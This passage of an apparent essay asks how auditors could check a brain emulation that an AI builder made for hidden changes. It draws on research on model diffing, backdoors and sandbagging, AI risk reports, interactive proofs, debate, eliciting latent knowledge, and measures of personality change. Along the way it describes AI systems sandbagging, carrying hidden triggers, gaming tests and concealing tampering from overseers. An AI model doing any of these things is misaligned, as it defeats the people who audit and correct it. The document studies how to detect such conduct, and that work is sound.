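*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes three other ways to compare two models. Auditors can subtract one model's internal settings from the other's and look for the strongest pattern in the difference. They can give both models the same ordinary text and average the difference in their internal activity over the first few words. Or they can compare the probabilities the models assign to each possible next word. *Diff Mining* (2026), which introduced the third method, reports that small shifts in these probabilities can reveal a change even when the text is unrelated to it and the models' visible answers look the same.

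*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that an AI agent that compared a model's activity before and after extra training was significantly better at working out the subject of that training than one that could only ask the model questions. The paper also notes that models stay very close to their original settings after such training, and a deliberate change is much easier to see when almost nothing else has changed.

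Auditors couldn't compare the nurse's emulation with her original brain so cleanly. They can't show the original the same letter and compare its activity with the emulation's, and even an emulation with no hidden changes will differ from the original in billions of places. They could compare it with a second builder's emulation instead. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) has begun to extend model diffing to AI systems with different designs, which is closer to comparing emulations from two builders.

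It is also unclear how well model diffing finds a change that stays dormant until something triggers it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* points out that researchers tested one method on triggered changes and another on changes that are always active, and scored the two methods too differently to compare the results.

### Reassurance that depends on weakness

AI companies already have to argue that their models aren't hiding dangerous aims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on eight claims, the first being that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It calls severe hidden misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in every context "very unlikely", and says the expected harm from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low. It lists as limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that context-dependent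 misalignment may be harder to find than it expects.

In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined this case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or its training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

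Nobody could give the same reassurance about a superintelligent builder. The emulated nurse would be no better than the real one at deceiving auditors, but the builder that designed the change could anticipate what the auditors would try. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods even for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that models may do well on existing tests only because training taught them to game those tests.

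The review also shows how much an outside auditor can depend on the company it audits. Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's internal report, not direct access to the evidence behind it, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. A patient should still want auditors who can examine the emulation directly and publish their findings without the builder's permission.

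### Removing a change without finding it

Some searches would fail however skilled the auditors were. Cryptographers have shown that someone can plant certain changes in a machine-learning model that no efficient test can find, as Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. The paper is about removing such changes without finding them first, which it compares to washing your hands, since washing removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there were none.

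They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers but gives the wrong answer to 15 percent of sums, scattered at random. Suppose you need 37 + 45. If that is one of the bad sums, asking again won't help. But you can pick a random number, such as 20, ask for 37 + 20 and 45 − 20, and then ask the program to add the two answers, 57 and 25, to get 82. All three steps will be right about 0.85³ = 61 percent of the time, so if you repeat this with many different random numbers, the correct answer will almost certainly win a majority vote, even if you don't know which sums the program gets wrong.

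This works because addition follows a rule that links the answer to one question with the answers to others. Goldwasser and colleagues extend the method to several kinds of mathematical function, and prove that some assumption about the correct answers is always necessary. Nobody knows a rule that would let you use the nurse's answers to random other questions to work out whether she would report a hospital. Goldwasser and colleagues' method also aims for good accuracy on average, but what the nurse does in a few rare situations may matter most.

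A more practical approach is to retrain the model. In the sandbagging experiment, training on a single correct example from the relevant test restored the full ability of both sandbagging models. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes a less direct method for models with a hidden trigger, in which the defender plants a second change with a known trigger and then trains the model to ignore it. Different planted changes can affect a model's internal activity in very similar ways, so removing the known one may also suppress the unknown one.

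Retraining an emulated person is much harder to justify. The trainers would need examples of what the real nurse would do, and if they were unsure, they would be training the emulation to match their own idea of her. Suppose they showed it many scenes in which the right response was to refuse the builder's documents. This might bring the emulation closer to the original if the builder had made it too trusting, but otherwise it would do harm by making it warier than the nurse ever was. Taylor and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem when the training that restored the sandbagging models' performance sometimes also raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging.

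The effects could also spread well beyond documents. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier research in which training language models on a narrow task made them misbehave much more broadly. A synapse that contributes to the nurse's distrust of officials may also contribute to her memories of the people who taught her to distrust them. The second method would be even worse, because the clinic would have to deliberately alter her and hope to undo the whole change.

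If auditors can narrow their suspicion to one circuit, the clinic would do better to have that circuit rebuilt from the scan. This at least relies on whatever evidence the scan contains about her brain, not on someone's opinion of how she should behave.

### Reading a whole mind

A thorough audit would also severely invade the nurse's privacy. The auditors could find out who she has loved, what she is ashamed of, and what she thinks of her sister, even without reading any of it directly from her neurons. They could ask her a question and, if she refused to answer, restore her saved state and try another approach. They could repeat this thousands of times without her remembering any of it.

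Her memories also contain other people's secrets. Hundreds of patients have confided in her, and she may know which colleague gave her the evidence against the hospital. She could consent to an audit on her own behalf, but not on behalf of her patients or colleague.

A person whose brain has been emulated might ask the auditors to stay out of her most private memories. But a builder that knew about the restriction could hide its changes there. Dividing the brain among several auditors, so that none of them saw all of it, would protect her better, but they might miss a change spread across the parts.

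A better compromise might be to run the audit on a sealed computer and let out only the results of tests agreed in advance, such as whether she signs the builder's documents more often than a bank's. Each yes-or-no result reveals at most one bit, so 10,000 results would reveal no more than about 1,250 characters of ordinary text, which is less than a page but enough to name the colleague. Agreeing the tests in advance would also prevent the auditors from following up unexpected findings, which is how the AI investigator discovered the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers.

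The auditors' copy of the emulation would itself be a risk, because anyone who stole it could question the emulated person for as long as they liked.

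## Proofs and arguments the builder could supply

The clinic could ask the builder to prove its claims, so that auditors would only have to check the proofs instead of searching through a person's mind for faults. A checker with far less computing power than the builder can confirm a surprising amount this way, and some kinds of proof reveal none of the private data behind a claim. But a proof needs an exact statement of what it proves, and nobody has written one for much of what the nurse cares about.

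### Questions a stronger party can't answer by bluffing

Suppose the builder claims that two large diagrams from the nurse's brain show different circuits, not one circuit with its neurons numbered in two ways. A person may have no practical way to compare the diagrams, but can secretly flip a coin to choose one, renumber its neurons at random, and ask the builder which diagram it came from. If the circuits differ, a powerful builder can always tell. If they are the same, the renumbered copy contains no clue and the builder can only guess. It would guess right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts.

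In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that asks unpredictable questions. The protocol is complete if an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim. It is sound if no prover has more than a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false one. Soundness doesn't depend on the prover's motives, so it would hold even if nobody trusted the builder.

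*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) cites the theorem IP = PSPACE as evidence of how much interaction helps. Roughly, a fast verifier can check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take far too long, but the prover may need impractical computing power. Lecture slides by Jin (2024) present a 2008 result by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum for a more realistic prover, in which the verifier's work grows only slightly faster than the length of the input.

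A simpler trick could help people check a simulated brain one step at a time. At each step, every neuron multiplies each of its inputs by the strength of the synapse it arrives through, then adds up the results. Suppose two neurons with activities of 1 and 3 both connect to neurons A and B. A's synapses have strengths 1 and 2, and B's have strengths 3 and 1, so A should receive 1×1 + 2×3 = 7 and B should receive 3×1 + 1×3 = 6.

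The checker secretly picks a weight for each receiving neuron, say 3 for A and 8 for B, and uses these weights to add up the synapse strengths from each sending neuron. The totals are 3×1 + 8×3 = 27 for the first sending neuron and 3×2 + 8×1 = 14 for the second. If the sending neurons' signals are 1 and 3 and the builder reports inputs of 7 to A and 6 to B, the checker finds that 3×7 + 8×6 = 69, which matches 27×1 + 14×3 = 69. A false report of 7 and 5 would give 61 instead of 69.

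The checker has to combine the synapses only once. After that, checking a step for 86 billion neurons would take about 170 billion multiplications, compared with 100 trillion, one per synapse, to recalculate the inputs. The builder could escape detection only if its errors happened to cancel out under weights it didn't know.

### Checking a learned rule with less data

The builder would also have to learn rules from data, such as how a synapse's appearance relates to its strength. *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) describes a seller who offers a model with 80 percent accuracy. The buyer can confirm that figure with a few examples, but doing so doesn't show whether a much better model was possible.

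Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, study when a buyer could check this with less data than it would take to learn the model. Let *D* be the true distribution of examples, and *L_D*(*h*) the chance that a rule *h* is wrong about a random example. Let *L_D*(*H*) be the lowest error that rules in an agreed class *H* can achieve. A rule is *ε*-good if

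*L_D*(*h*) ≤ *L_D*(*H*) + *ε*

A class is "PAC verifiable" (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") if some protocol meets two conditions with probability at least 1 − *δ*. The verifier ends up with an *ε*-good rule if the prover is honest, and if the prover is dishonest, the verifier either rejects or still gets one. The honest prover and the verifier must be efficient, but the dishonest prover can have unlimited computing power.

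The hard part is showing that no other rule in the class does much better. Suppose every allowed rule predicts that a neuron fires when its input exceeds some threshold, and the builder's rule is wrong 12 percent of the time. The builder points out that the neuron fired with an input below 4 in 10 percent of recordings, and stayed silent with an input above 6 in another 10 percent. A rule with a threshold below 4 is wrong in all the silent cases, and a rule with a threshold of 4 or more is wrong in all the firing cases. Every rule is therefore wrong at least 10 percent of the time, so the builder's is within 2 percentage points of the best. The checker needs only enough recordings to confirm the two 10 percent figures.

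Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to rules that combine *d* thresholds. Learning such a rule takes a number of examples proportional to *d*, but verifying one takes only about √*d*. If *d* were a million, verification would take thousands of examples instead of millions, depending on the constants. Their verifier uses a looser standard and may accept a rule with up to twice the lowest possible error, plus *ε*. They also found a class of rules for which verifying takes about as many examples as learning. Mutreja et al. (2022) later proved in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* that verification needs at least about √*d* examples, where *d* here is a standard measure of the class's complexity.

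In another of Goldwasser and colleagues' protocols, the prover can choose its experiments but the verifier sees only random examples. The verifier asks the prover for experimental results and mixes in questions whose answers it already knows. A clinic could similarly ask the builder about recordings that the clinic had withheld from it.

All of this assumes the verifier can get fresh examples from the true distribution. A laboratory could get them from donated tissue to check a general rule about synapses. To check a rule about the nurse's own responses, the clinic would need recordings made before the scan. The guarantee also covers only average error, so a rule that failed only when the builder's name was on a document could still be *ε*-good. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) addresses part of this problem with models that prove to a verifier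 that individual answers are correct.

### Which claims the builder could prove

A company could train a model exactly as promised and still deliver a bad one if the training data were skewed or the method worked poorly. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore distinguish proving that a computation ran correctly from proving that its result is good. A similar distinction applies to claims about the nurse's emulation.

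| Claim | What could establish it |
|---|---|
| The program solves the stated equations to within a set error at each step | Mathematical proof |
| The parameters came from a published procedure run on the fixed scan | Cryptographic proof |
| The equations describe how human neurons behave | Experiments on neurons |
| The procedure reads a synapse's strength correctly from its image | Measurements of synapses in donated tissue |
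| The emulation has the nurse's character | Unclear, because nobody has agreed on an exact statement of the claim |

The error limit applies to each step because chaos would make a limit for a whole day too loose to be useful.

The proof about the parameters would be most valuable if the builder had to publish a fingerprint of its procedure before the nurse's scan existed. The builder then couldn't adjust her emulation by hand after learning whose brain it had. But the procedure might contain a hidden rule, such as one that makes every judge more trusting. The builder could still prove that it had followed the procedure exactly, and if the procedure had trillions of learned settings, nobody could find the rule by reading them.

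### How much proof AI systems can write

Until recently, proofs about software took too much work for most programs. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

AI systems can now write much longer computer-checked proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. A landmark 2005 proof of the four-colour theorem has about 60,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

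Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The proofs ran to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). At seL4's rate of 10,000 lines per person-year, writing them by hand would have taken 18,000 person-years.

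This comparison overstates the newer work, because lines of proof vary in value and the two projects proved different things. The seL4 proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the new proofs rule out crashes from specified starting points, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a modelled computer. The newer work is still useful. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that it uncovered hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed.

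Nobody has to read the 180 million lines. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small, verified program can check each proof and reject invalid ones, so it doesn't matter if the AI sometimes writes nonsense. A superintelligence might find a flaw in one checker, so the clinic would want several checkers written independently.

The core of an emulation program might be short, because it applies the same few kinds of equation to billions of neurons. Nearly all of the emulation would be data. Proving that the program solves its equations may therefore be much easier than establishing that the data describe the nurse.

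### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The checking program doesn't check whether a theorem means what people think it means. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an AI system that had to translate a deliberately false claim into formal mathematics. The claim was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51, though the right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The system restricted *x* to whole numbers. No whole number makes 3ˣ equal 5, and in logic a condition that is never true implies anything, so the false claim became a provable theorem.

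A builder could do the same with a theorem that its program is accurate "whenever no neuron receives more than 100 inputs at once". If real neurons often receive more, the theorem is true but gives almost no evidence that the emulation is accurate.

A formal description can also describe the wrong thing. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which Claude had to write a specification of how a real program, Etcd, implements a well-known method. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of the method, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. A builder asked for the nurse's brain might similarly return a typical brain. Across leading models, such specifications scored nearly 100 percent for correct syntax but only about 46 percent for matching the actual code.

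Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about these methods but points out that people mean many different things by "formally verified". For an emulation, people would have to write the theorem's statement themselves, or at least understand every part of it. They could do that for the program's equations, but to state that the emulated nurse trusts the builder no more than the real nurse did, they would have to define trust in terms of simulated neurons, and nobody knows how to do that.

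### Letting two AI systems argue

People might be able to judge an argument even when nobody can write an exact statement to prove. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which one AI system defends an answer and another attacks it. The two systems break their disagreement into smaller claims until they reach one that a person can judge directly. In theory, if the debaters had unlimited computing power, a person could judge the same wide range of problems as a verifier in an interactive proof. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the theory of debate should centre on learning, though it acknowledges the temptation to conclude that people could supervise AI systems on all of these problems.

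Real debaters also have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this by making an argument whose flaw nobody can find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this problem of obfuscated arguments with a huge number that is the product of two primes. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. It divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none contains a factor. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, so one of these claims must be false. But to identify which one, they would have to find a factor, which neither can do in a reasonable time. A debater might likewise know that somebody had altered an emulation but be unable to say where.

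In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution, the second debater only has to estimate how likely each smaller claim is to be true, not find the flaw. The first debater earns rewards by showing that these estimates are wrong. If one of 100 claims is false and neither debater knows which, the second can give each a 1 percent chance of being false. The first debater then can't find an estimate that is far off, so it gains very little.

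This method works only for arguments that remain valid when a few of their parts turn out to be wrong, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stable arguments. It therefore rejects some correct arguments. An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three of the authors later found and fixed the error.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler method in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. If the second debater shows that an argument depends too much on a few of its parts, the first debater loses. Otherwise, the second debater randomly picks a part to examine, with carefully chosen odds. This makes honesty the best strategy on every question, whereas the earlier method guarantees this only on average.

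Suppose the clinic wants to know whether a circuit in the nurse's brain was measured or guessed. The circuit has 99 synapses, and the clinic counts it as measured if the scan determined the strengths of at least 50. The builder claims that the scan determined 66. If the circuit doesn't qualify, the scan determined at most 49, so at least 17 of the 66 claims are false. Checking 10 of the 66 claims at random would expose at least one false claim about 96 percent of the time.

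If the builder claims exactly 50, a single false claim could change the verdict, and checking 10 would find it only 20 percent of the time. Under Li and colleagues' rules, the builder would lose for making such a fragile argument.

The saving grows when each claim rests on further claims. In a five-level argument with 99 parts at each step, a full check would cover 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, claims. If every step is as stable as a two-thirds majority, a single debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 (4⁵) chance of exposing a lie, so about 3,000 debates would expose it 95 percent of the time. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgment only by asking for verdicts.

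The clinic may care most about a claim that isn't stable, such as the claim that the builder altered none of the 99 synapses. A single false claim changes the answer, so the second debater has to examine all 99. Debate can therefore give good evidence that the builder measured most of a circuit, but it doesn't reduce the work of ruling out one small, deliberate change.

The debate must also end in a question that a person can judge. For example, a person could look at the raw image and see whether it shows a synapse. But if the builder claims to have inferred a receptor's strength from a texture that no person can see, the debate may never reach such a question.

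Experiments give some support for debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which judges were more accurate with two AI systems arguing for opposing answers than with a single AI adviser that was assigned the wrong answer half the time. With human advisers, many errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with AI judges, about scientific and technological discoveries. The weaker models' failure to correct their judgments is a warning to a clinic that might want such a model to judge in people's place.

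Even honest debaters can mislead a judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that the framing of true evidence can change how people interpret it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using oversight methods such as debate in production.

### Asking the builder what it knows

The builder may know which circuits it guessed, so the clinic could ask it, if there were a way to get honest answers. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, examine this problem with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond, which people watch through a camera. The AI might find a plan in which a thief takes the diamond but the camera keeps showing it in place. To predict what the camera will show, the AI must in some sense know about the tampering, and the problem is how to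 train it to report what it knows.

Training part of the AI, the reporter, on questions whose answers people know doesn't guarantee that it will answer harder ones honestly. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training can't distinguish. The "direct translator" puts what the AI knows into human terms, while the "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after seeing the same evidence. Both give correct answers as long as people can tell what happened, but only the direct translator would report tampering that people can't detect. If the people who write the training answers make a mistake, training favours the human simulator, because the simulator makes the same mistake.

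A direct translator would report whether the builder took the synaptic strengths in the nurse's circuit from the scan, while a human simulator would report what an expert would conclude from the finished images. If the builder had filled a gap with sharp, realistic synapses, the expert would think the builder had measured them, so the human simulator would answer "measured".

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to compare situations that look identical to people but actually differ. The clinic could create such a pair by giving the builder the same raw image of tissue twice, once with a synapse secretly erased. If the builder restored the synapse perfectly, the finished images would match, and a reporter that simulated an expert looking at them would give the same answer both times. Training could reward a reporter for telling the two cases apart. But the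 clinic's staff know about the erasure, so the reporter might learn to predict what they would write, and it could still be wrong about gaps they didn't know about.

The question may also not fit the way the builder works. The builder might have combined faint evidence from the image with knowledge of thousands of other brains, so neither "measured" nor "guessed" would be quite right. Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report* identifies the core difficulty as learning to map an AI's model of the world onto a human's.

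The clinic could check whether the nurse's images of the circuit influenced the strengths in the emulation without relying on the builder's honesty. It could ask the builder to rerun its published procedure with those images swapped for images of a similar circuit from a donor, and to supply a cryptographic proof that it had run the procedure correctly both times. If the strengths stayed the same, the nurse's images hadn't determined them, whatever the reporter had answered. If the strengths changed, the clinic would know that the images had some influence, but not that the strengths were right. For chemistry that the scan never recorded, there would be no images to swap, and the clinic should treat every setting as a guess.

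## Measuring changes in values and personality

If the builder had to guess at some of the nurse's chemistry, the clinic could still look for signs that the guesses had changed her. It would measure her character before the scan and compare it with the emulation's. Psychologists and doctors already do this with people who have had therapy, brain injuries or brain surgery, and their results suggest how large a change has to be to be detectable.

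### Recording a person before the scan

After a destructive scan, the clinic can't add to the baseline. If someone invents a better test of honesty a year later, the emulation can take it, but nobody can find out how the nurse would have done. The clinic should therefore measure more before the scan than it expects to need.

Questionnaires are cheap, and scores from thousands of other people are available for comparison. But they record what the nurse says about herself, which even a fairly crude imitation can reproduce. Choices with real stakes better show how she behaves. The clinic could pay her for her time under a contract with an unfair clause on page six, and note whether she finds it. The emulation would need a test that matters as much to it, since it might have little use for money but care a great deal about who controls its computer.

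Moral dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague whose concealed mistake hurt nobody, could test what she thinks people owe one another. The emulation should remember the dilemmas she answered before the scan, so the clinic would need new ones. It would also have to try both sets on other people to confirm that they are comparable.

Reaction times are harder to fake, but they depend partly on nerves and muscles that the emulation no longer has. Some tests reduce this problem by comparing two reaction times. In the Stroop test, one of Linssen and Koene's examples, people name the ink colour of a printed word. They are slower when the word "red" appears in green ink than when it appears in red. A slow hand or a fast computer interface would affect both times about equally, so the difference between them still gives some information about attention.

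The nurse's sister and former colleagues could describe her personality before the scan and the emulation's personality after it. Because they would know which one they were describing, they might look too hard for faults or refuse to see any. The clinic could also show them short, undated recordings from before and after the scan and ask how trusting she seems in each.

An emulation that expected to be replaced after a bad result would have a strong reason to give the answers it thought the clinic wanted. Linssen and Koene point out that test designers can include checks for exaggeration and inconsistency, though these work less well against someone who remembers the original answers.

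The nurse should also help to decide what the clinic measures. In *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024) asked people about to have electrodes implanted in their brains to treat Parkinson's disease to name the three personal characteristics they most feared losing. Many chose something related to positive emotion, such as humour or optimism, and standard personality tests don't measure many of the characteristics they named. The patient and a partner, relative or friend then rated how strongly the patient showed each one, before surgery and twice afterwards. Most earlier studies had asked people to remember, months or years later, what the patient used to be like. The nurse might well name her suspicion of people in authority, which few clinics would think to protect.

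### When a difference is more than noise

People rarely get exactly the same score twice. Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, proposed a way to judge whether a therapy patient has changed by more than a test's ordinary error. Their reliable change index divides the difference between two scores by the typical size of the differences that would appear if nobody had changed:

RCI = (*x*₂ − *x*₁) / (SD × √2 × √(1 − *r*))

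Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the scores before and after. SD, the standard deviation, measures how widely scores vary between people. The reliability *r* measures how closely people's scores agree when they repeat the test, and 1 means perfect agreement. Without a real change, an index above 1.96 or below −1.96 would occur only about 5 percent of the time.

Suppose a test of distrust has a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.85. The typical error in one score is 10 × √0.15, or about 3.9 points. The difference between two scores contains the errors of both, so its typical error is √2 times as large, about 5.5 points. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of 10.7 points, which is more than the test's standard deviation.

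That is a large change in a person. A fall of 10 points could take the nurse from more distrustful than 93 percent of people to more distrustful than 69 percent, and the index would still be too small to rule out noise. A small index is therefore not evidence that she is unchanged. If the emulation's true level of distrust were 5 points lower than hers, one test before and one after would miss the difference about 85 percent of the time.

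The threshold depends on which kind of reliability the clinic uses. *Reliable and Clinically Significant Change (RCSC)*, a guide to the method, explains that internal reliability, which measures how consistent the answers to a test's questions are with one another, is almost always higher than test-retest reliability. Retesting also picks up real changes between the two sessions, such as a change of mood. With an internal reliability of 0.95, the threshold would fall to 6.2 points, but the clinic would then flag people for ordinary fluctuations. Test-retest reliability is the better choice because the clinic mainly wants to know whether the nurse has changed more than people usually do in the same period.

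Merner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between patients' average ratings of their three characteristics 6 and 12 months after surgery. On a scale with a standard deviation of 10, the threshold would then be 11.5 points. Opinions can shift even over a few weeks. In the study that built imitations of 1,052 Americans from interviews, participants repeated only about 81 percent of their survey answers two weeks later. If a set of moral dilemmas had a reliability of just 0.5, the emulation's score would have to change by 19.6 points, nearly two standard deviations, to pass the threshold, so the clinic could miss even a drastic change in the nurse's values.

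Testing many traits produces more false alarms. An unchanged person would exceed the threshold on one or two of 30 scales by chance. The clinic should decide before the scan which few scales matter most, and treat a score over the threshold on any other scale as a reason to test again.

### Smaller shifts, and shifts that patients share

Averaging several tests reduces the error, so four tests before the scan and four after would halve the threshold if the errors were independent. The clinic should spread the baseline tests over months, because four tests in one bad week would all reflect that week.

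The emulation can take a test as often as it is willing to, but no baseline tests can be added after the scan. With a single baseline test, the threshold could never fall below 7.6 points, however often the emulation took the test. The table uses the same test as before and assumes that scores differ only because of measurement error.

| What the clinic compares | Smallest shift that stands out |
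|---|---|
| One person, 1 test before and 1 after | 10.7 points |
| One person, 4 tests before and 4 after | 5.4 points |
| One person, 4 tests before and any number after | 3.8 points at best |
| Average of 100 people, 1 test before and 1 after | 1.1 points |
| Average of 1,000 people, 1 test before and 1 after | 0.3 points |

Repetition also makes people better at some tests. *The standard error in the Jacobson and Truax Reliable Change Index* mentions a version of the index, by Chelune and colleagues, that accounts for practice effects. An emulation should benefit from the nurse's practice as well as its own, so the clinic would have to compare it with ordinary people who had taken the test as many times as the nurse and the emulation combined.

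The last two rows of the table show why a clinic should pool its results. If every emulation were 2 points more trusting than the original, no single patient's result would reveal it, but the average of 100 patients would, because that average is normally accurate to about 1 point. Counting the patients who pass the threshold would work much less well. *Reliable and Clinically Significant Change (RCSC)* notes that the share of people who show reliable change can be compared with the 5 percent expected if nothing had happened. A 2-point shift would raise that share only to about 6.5 percent, and a clinic could not distinguish 6 or 7 patients in 100 from the usual 5.

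The clearest sign of a systematic fault is that many emulations change in the same direction. Damage to individual scans, such as a fold in one brain and a torn slice in another, would make some people more trusting and others less, so the effects would tend to cancel out across the group. A biased rule for estimating synapses would push everyone in the same direction, as would an AI builder that favored trusting personalities.

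The clinic would have to distinguish such a shift from the pull towards the average that occurs when the builder honestly fills gaps with typical values. Unreliable tests produce a similar pull on their own. Jacobson and Truax give a formula for estimating a person's true score, which moves the observed score towards the group's average in proportion to the test's unreliability. With a reliability of 0.85, someone who scores 20 points above average would be expected to score about 17 above it next time without having changed, and someone who scores 20 below would be expected to score about 17 below. If emulations of people who started 20 above averaged 14 above, and emulations of people who started 20 below averaged 14 below, the builder would probably be filling gaps with typical values. If the first group averaged 14 above and the second 20 below, both would be 3 points lower than expected,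 which typical values couldn't explain.

Pooling doesn't help the first few patients, because there is nobody to compare them with. If a clinic discovered with its thousandth patient that the method made people more trusting, it would probably have already changed the previous 999 in the same way.

### The changes that make someone seem a different person

Some changes matter far more than others to the people around a patient. Strohminger and Nichols (2015) surveyed 248 people, mostly spouses, about a family member with one of three diseases. Frontotemporal dementia often makes people dishonest, tactless or unfeeling. Alzheimer's disease is better known for damaging memory. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) mainly impairs movement, so they used it as a comparison.

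The relatives rated the patient's symptoms and how much the patient had changed on 30 traits. Fifteen were moral, such as honesty, loyalty and compassion, and fifteen had little to do with morality, such as humour, creativity and energy. The relatives also answered four questions about identity, including whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger.

All three diseases interfered with daily life to a similar degree, but they affected perceived identity very differently. On a five-point scale for whether the patient was "still the same person underneath", the average was 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia. When Strohminger and Nichols analysed all the symptoms together, moral change was by far the best predictor of perceived identity change. An increase of one standard deviation in moral change was associated with an increase of 0.73 standard deviations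 in perceived identity change. Language problems had a small effect, of 0.15. Memory loss, depression and change in non-moral traits had no measurable effect.

Pacific Standard's *Identity Is Lost Without A Moral Compass* explains that the two researchers had earlier found the same priority in imagined cases, such as a friend who becomes a jerk. The survey extends the finding to real illness, but it has weaknesses. The participants were volunteers from online support groups, and the same person judged both the moral change and the loss of identity, so someone who felt estranged might have rated the patient's morals more harshly. That alone wouldn't explain why changes in the other fifteen traits, which the same people rated on the same scale, made no difference. The result for memory is less certain than the headline suggests. Among the 114 Alzheimer's patients analysed separately, memory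 loss had an estimated effect of 0.28, about half that of moral change. This wasn't statistically significant, but the group was too small to rule out an effect.

If these results extend to emulations, relatives might forgive many missing memories but be horrified by a modest loss of kindness, so the clinic should not spend most of its effort quizzing the emulation about the nurse's past. However, the survey measured how patients seem to other people. Strohminger and Nichols suggest that competence may matter more when people judge themselves, so the nurse might care more than her sister would about losing her nursing skills.

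### What patients and their relatives notice

Brain injuries show that physical changes to the brain can cause lasting changes in character. In *Personality change after traumatic brain injury*, Burns, Jones and colleagues (2026) reviewed 101 studies and estimated that about 28 percent of patients meet the criteria for a personality disorder caused by the injury. With looser definitions of personality change, the estimate rises to 68 percent, but that figure falls to about 43 percent after a correction for unpublished studies and rises to 74 percent when one unusual study is excluded. The changes mostly persisted for years.

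A standard questionnaire could miss many changes in personality. Burns and colleagues describe two studies that used a well-known personality inventory and found few changes in the first year after an injury. In other studies, relatives reported changes in 60 percent of patients at one year. The relatives may have noticed things the questionnaire didn't cover, or may have counted fatigue and depression as changes in personality, as many researchers in this field do. Either way, a clinic that relied on one inventory might approve an emulation whose family hardly recognised it.

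People can also agree that someone has changed but disagree about how. In one small study that Burns and colleagues describe, 69 percent of patients and 80 percent of relatives reported a change five years after severe injuries. But the two groups agreed on almost nothing about which traits had changed, apart from a decrease in excitability.

Deep brain stimulation, which Merner and colleagues studied, is a closer comparison because doctors can assess patients before they alter the brain. The electrodes deliver a small current to regions that control movement, which are near regions involved in thought and emotion. *Subthalamic nucleus physiology is correlated with deep brain stimulation* (Levy, Zurawel and colleagues, 2023) compared ratings of 48 patients' personality and speech by the patients, their caregivers and clinicians. The three groups gave similar ratings before surgery. More than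 a year later, caregivers and clinicians reported a significant decline, while the patients' ratings had not changed significantly. On the scale for personality problems, caregivers' scores worsened by 11.7 points and patients' scores by 3.7. The caregivers' result was only borderline statistically significant, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

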